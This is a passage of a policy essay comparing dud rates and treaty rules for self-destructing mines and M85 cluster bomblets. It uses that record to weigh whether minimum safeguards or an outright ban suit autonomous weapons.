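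American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. According to POGO, a Washington watchdog group that summarised a report by congressional auditors, the stated failure rate was 0.01%, which would have left about 12 duds. A contractor who cleared one sector of Kuwait reported 1,977 duds, about 1.7% of all the mines used. The Department of Defense replied that the auditors' draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. The auditors' own report, GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), concluded that the effect of using these mines in the war was unknown.

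If the contractor's count was right and the other sectors held few duds, the mines failed about 170 times as often as promised but would still have met the 10% limit that states adopted five years later. A count of duds is not enough to tell whether they would also have met the limit of one in a thousand, because that depends on how many had dead batteries.

Some officers did not trust the devices either. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many had privately said they would never use scatterable mines where their own soldiers had to operate. This is second-hand testimony published by an organisation that wanted a ban, but the officers had no obvious reason to criticise their own equipment.

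The evidence is better for cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller bomblets. One bomblet, the M85, has a self-destruct mechanism in case its impact fuze fails, and its supporters claimed that fewer than 1% would be left unexploded. A Norwegian test in 2006 found a rate slightly above 1%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the bomblet in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for a firm conclusion, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. These estimates are conservative because they exclude cases where a whole container had failed to open properly.

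The report came from Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that wanted a ban, with funding from the Norwegian government, which launched the treaty talks. But the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute co-wrote it, and Norway had M85s in its own stockpile. Some findings favoured the M85, which failed much less often than American bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues could not tell how much of that difference the mechanism explained, because the bomblets also differed in age, storage and quality.

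They give several reasons why the tests had overstated the bomblets' reliability. Testers fired on to hard ground, where the impact fuze usually worked, so the self-destruct mechanism was hardly tested. The bomblets in the Norwegian test were also six or seven years newer than those used in Lebanon. In combat, a stronger firing charge made the shell spin faster and damaged more of its contents. Some bomblets were crushed on leaving the shell or hit by fragments before they had armed, so neither mechanism could work. A back-up adds little protection if the same damage disables both devices. A mine that needs electricity to explode is safer in this respect, because it stops working when its battery is flat, even if other parts have failed.

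Testing a weapon in the wrong conditions can also make it look worse. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports a dud rate of 23% for one group of American rockets, but the army had cooled them to −25°F (about −32°C) before testing them and had not retested them at temperatures like those of the Gulf War.

Manufacturers could improve the figures by changing what they counted. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which left out duds that had not armed. King and colleagues reject this distinction because rough handling can arm and detonate an unarmed dud. The M85's reported failure rate was therefore 0.06%, just over 1% or about 10%, depending on where the duds were counted and which were left out. A drone manufacturer could similarly count only the surrenders it considers clear.

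### The cluster treaty counts and weighs

During the negotiations on cluster munitions, some states wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms, or those with a failure rate below a limit such as 1%. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) did neither. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon with explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
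- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Bomblets of the M85's type weigh around 300 grams, and the British shells fired at Basra in 2003 held about 50 each. The M85 therefore fails the first two criteria regardless of its test results, and anyone can confirm this by counting and weighing the bomblets.

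Limiting the number of submunitions also matters because even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough are fired. British forces used about 100,000 M85 submunitions at Basra, and Norwegian People's Aid calculates that even a 1% failure rate would have left 1,000 duds. Cheap drones used in large numbers raise the same problem. If their software wrongly kills only one in every 1,000 soldiers who try to surrender, and 10,000 try, it will kill about ten.

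A submunition that detects and engages its own target is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. So the states that banned cluster munitions exempted a small class of autonomous weapons, provided that each munition carried only a few such submunitions and that they could switch themselves off.

### Did the minimum delay the ban on mines?

Amended Protocol II clearly did not delay a ban on anti-personnel mines for long. Negotiators adopted the protocol in May 1996, and by September 1997 a separate group of governments had agreed to a ban. States signed the ban treaty in December 1997, a year before the amended protocol entered into force. The treaty's preamble, reprinted in National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, states that mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week. According to the ICRC, most states had concluded that restrictions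 were not enough. Disappointment with the protocol may have helped the campaign for a ban, because supporters could point to how little the CCW had achieved after years of work.

Other weapons followed different paths:

| Weapon | Built-in safeguard required before a ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Certain exploding bullets | None | 1868 |
| Sea contact mines | 1907 | None |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1995 |
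| Anti-personnel mines | 1980, with figures added in 1996 | 1997 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 1980, weaker than for anti-personnel mines in 1996 | None |
| Cluster munitions | None | 2008 |

Only one of the three weapons with a required safeguard was later banned, while all three without one were. This doesn't show that states are more likely to ban a weapon if they haven't first required a safeguard, because the list leaves out every weapon that has neither a safeguard nor a ban. Sea mines and anti-vehicle mines probably escaped a ban because armed forces value them and they injure people on foot less often. CCW members also spent years trying to agree on stricter rules for how long anti-vehicle mines may stay active, but the consensus rule blocked those rules as well as a ban.

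### The case that safeguards make a weapon respectable

Campaigners worry that a technical standard separates acceptable versions of a weapon from bad ones, and that every manufacturer will then claim to make the acceptable kind. This nearly happened with the M85 bomblet. If negotiators had written a 1% limit on failure rates into the cluster munitions treaty and relied on manufacturers' tests, the M85 could have stayed legal even though about one in ten was left unexploded on the ground.

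Governments have since cited safeguards to defend weapons that other countries have banned. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the mine ban, and stressed that the mines would stop working within two weeks at most. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster treaty. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) responds to claims made around that time that new self-destruct mechanisms had greatly reduced the danger, saying that no bomblet on the market or in development changes the conclusions of the M85 study. But the notice, from a group that campaigned for the ban, also recommends "sensor-fuzed weapons" as an alternative. The cluster treaty's exemption was written for weapons of that kind 17 years earlier.

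Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons focus increasingly on compliance with international law and risk playing down the broader importance of human control. A list of required tests could make this worse, since a state that passed them could answer every objection about compliance.

Negotiating minimum safeguards first may also use up the time when a ban would be easiest to agree. The ICRC considers the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers the most successful, because states adopted them before armies had fielded the weapons and had something to give up. Human Rights Watch (2026) made the same argument in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urging states to start negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Drones already choose targets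 in Ukraine, so states have lost part of the chance to act that early.

Campaigners also argue that states can get more than a minimum. Stop Killer Robots points out that states can propose a protocol in writing under Article 8 of the CCW, and that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of at least 65 parties agree. In August, 66 parties backed negotiations, only one more than needed, and supporting negotiations in principle is easier than defying the major military powers in a vote. The conference could not make those powers join a protocol, but the campaign against land mines succeeded without them.

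### The case for taking what is available

A ban protects people only from states that accept it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea have not joined the mine ban, but all seven are among the 106 parties to Amended Protocol II listed in the United Nations treaty register. It is hard to check whether these seven states obey the protocol, but other governments can at least accuse them of breaking a rule they accepted.

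The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty strengthen this argument. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, because they feared a Russian attack. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect during a war. All six states are still bound by Amended Protocol II, without which they would have only general law to fall back on. If Finland scatters anti-personnel mines along its border, the protocol's 30-day and 120-day limits still apply.

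Besides narrow prohibitions, Chang recommends voluntary technical standards and national rules. He worries that states will cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race, which is a reason to agree on tests soon. The record supports voluntary and national rules less well than narrow prohibitions. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older cluster shells to Ukraine.

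Opposing a weak rule can also mean losing the restrictions it contains. In November 2011 CCW members considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed newer ones with certain safeguards. About 50 states opposed it, many because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had already banned. The United States said the protocol would have barred it from using munitions containing more than 100 million bomblets. The opposing states kept the 2008 standard clear, but CCW members did not adopt the partial ban.

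Whether minimum safeguards do more good than harm depends on how many deaths they prevent and how long they delay a ban, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose autonomous weapons wrongly kill 1,000 people a year, and states responsible for 30% of those deaths would join a ban in five years' time. The ban would save 300 people a year. Minimum safeguards that every state accepts today and that prevent 20% of the deaths would save 200 people a year, or 1,000 before the ban was due. If the safeguards then delayed the ban, 100 more people would die in each year of delay than under the ban. The delay would have to last more than ten years before the safeguards did more harm than good.

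If the minimum prevented only 5% of the deaths, it would save 250 people in the first five years. Each year of delay to a ban would then lead to 250 more deaths, so a delay of more than one year would cause more deaths than the minimum prevented. Campaigners are therefore right to fear an ineffective minimum, since even a short delay would outweigh its benefits, but an effective one is worth having even if it delays a ban for a long time. The M85's supporters thought its safeguard was effective until a count of unexploded bomblets in Lebanon showed otherwise.

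### Does existing law suffice?

Several military powers, including Russia and Israel, argue that IHL already covers autonomous weapons. The 1907 convention offers some support for this view, because its drafters wrote about contact mines and engineers later invented other kinds of mine. A general ban on indiscriminate attacks does not become outdated when weapons change. A technical rule may also encourage an army to do the minimum and assume everything else is lawful. And a government that ignores the duty to spare civilians will probably also ignore a rule about timers.

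Amended Protocol II addresses the second of these objections. Besides meeting the technical requirements, armies must take all feasible precautions, such as fences, signs and warnings, and must not use mines indiscriminately. The ICRC takes the same view of autonomous weapons. If an army could feasibly use a piloted weapon that would let someone call off the attack, the law may require the army to choose it, whatever safeguards are built into the autonomous one.

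The history of land mines is evidence against relying on general law alone. Additional Protocol I had prohibited indiscriminate attacks since 1977, but mines were still maiming hundreds of people a week twenty years later. This was partly because some armies broke the law, but general law also leaves too much open. No lawyer could derive a 30-day limit from the words "all feasible precautions". The ICRC adds that states have often restricted weapons that general law would not forbid in every case, because they judged the military benefit too small for the risk.

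A treaty on a specific weapon can also bind states that have refused a more general treaty. Under Additional Protocol I, houses, schools and places of worship are presumed, in cases of doubt, not to be in military use. Amended Protocol II repeats this rule for mines. The United States, Israel and India never joined Additional Protocol I, but they accepted the rule for mines by joining Amended Protocol II.

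### Why a timer is a poor model for judgment

A self-destruct timer works the same way whether a soldier, a child or nobody is nearby, so testers only have to count how many fail. Software meant to spare people who surrender is harder to test because it has to interpret sensor data. If testers misjudged the failure rate of a mechanical bomblet by a factor of about ten, they could misjudge that of such software by far more.

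Mistakes by military AI are also harder to find afterwards. King and colleagues could correct the official failure rate for bomblets because unexploded ones stayed in the fields of southern Lebanon, but an AI weapon that kills a surrendering soldier may leave no such evidence. A drone's software can also change after it leaves the factory, unlike a mine's timer.

Armies have more reason to want a timer in a mine than restraint in a drone's software. Their own troops may have to cross the minefield, and a mine that lasts only a month has usually served its purpose by then. A drone that holds fire loses the target just when the army wants to hit it. So even if states accept timers in mines and keep them working, they may not do the same for restraint in software.

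These differences also make a ban harder to verify. The cluster munitions treaty requires a state to destroy its stockpile within eight years, and others can see whether the bunkers are empty. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, so a state could comply with a ban and then break it with an update. Inspectors could easily identify an autonomous drone only when its hardware rules out a pilot, as when an attack drone has neither an antenna nor an optical fibre.
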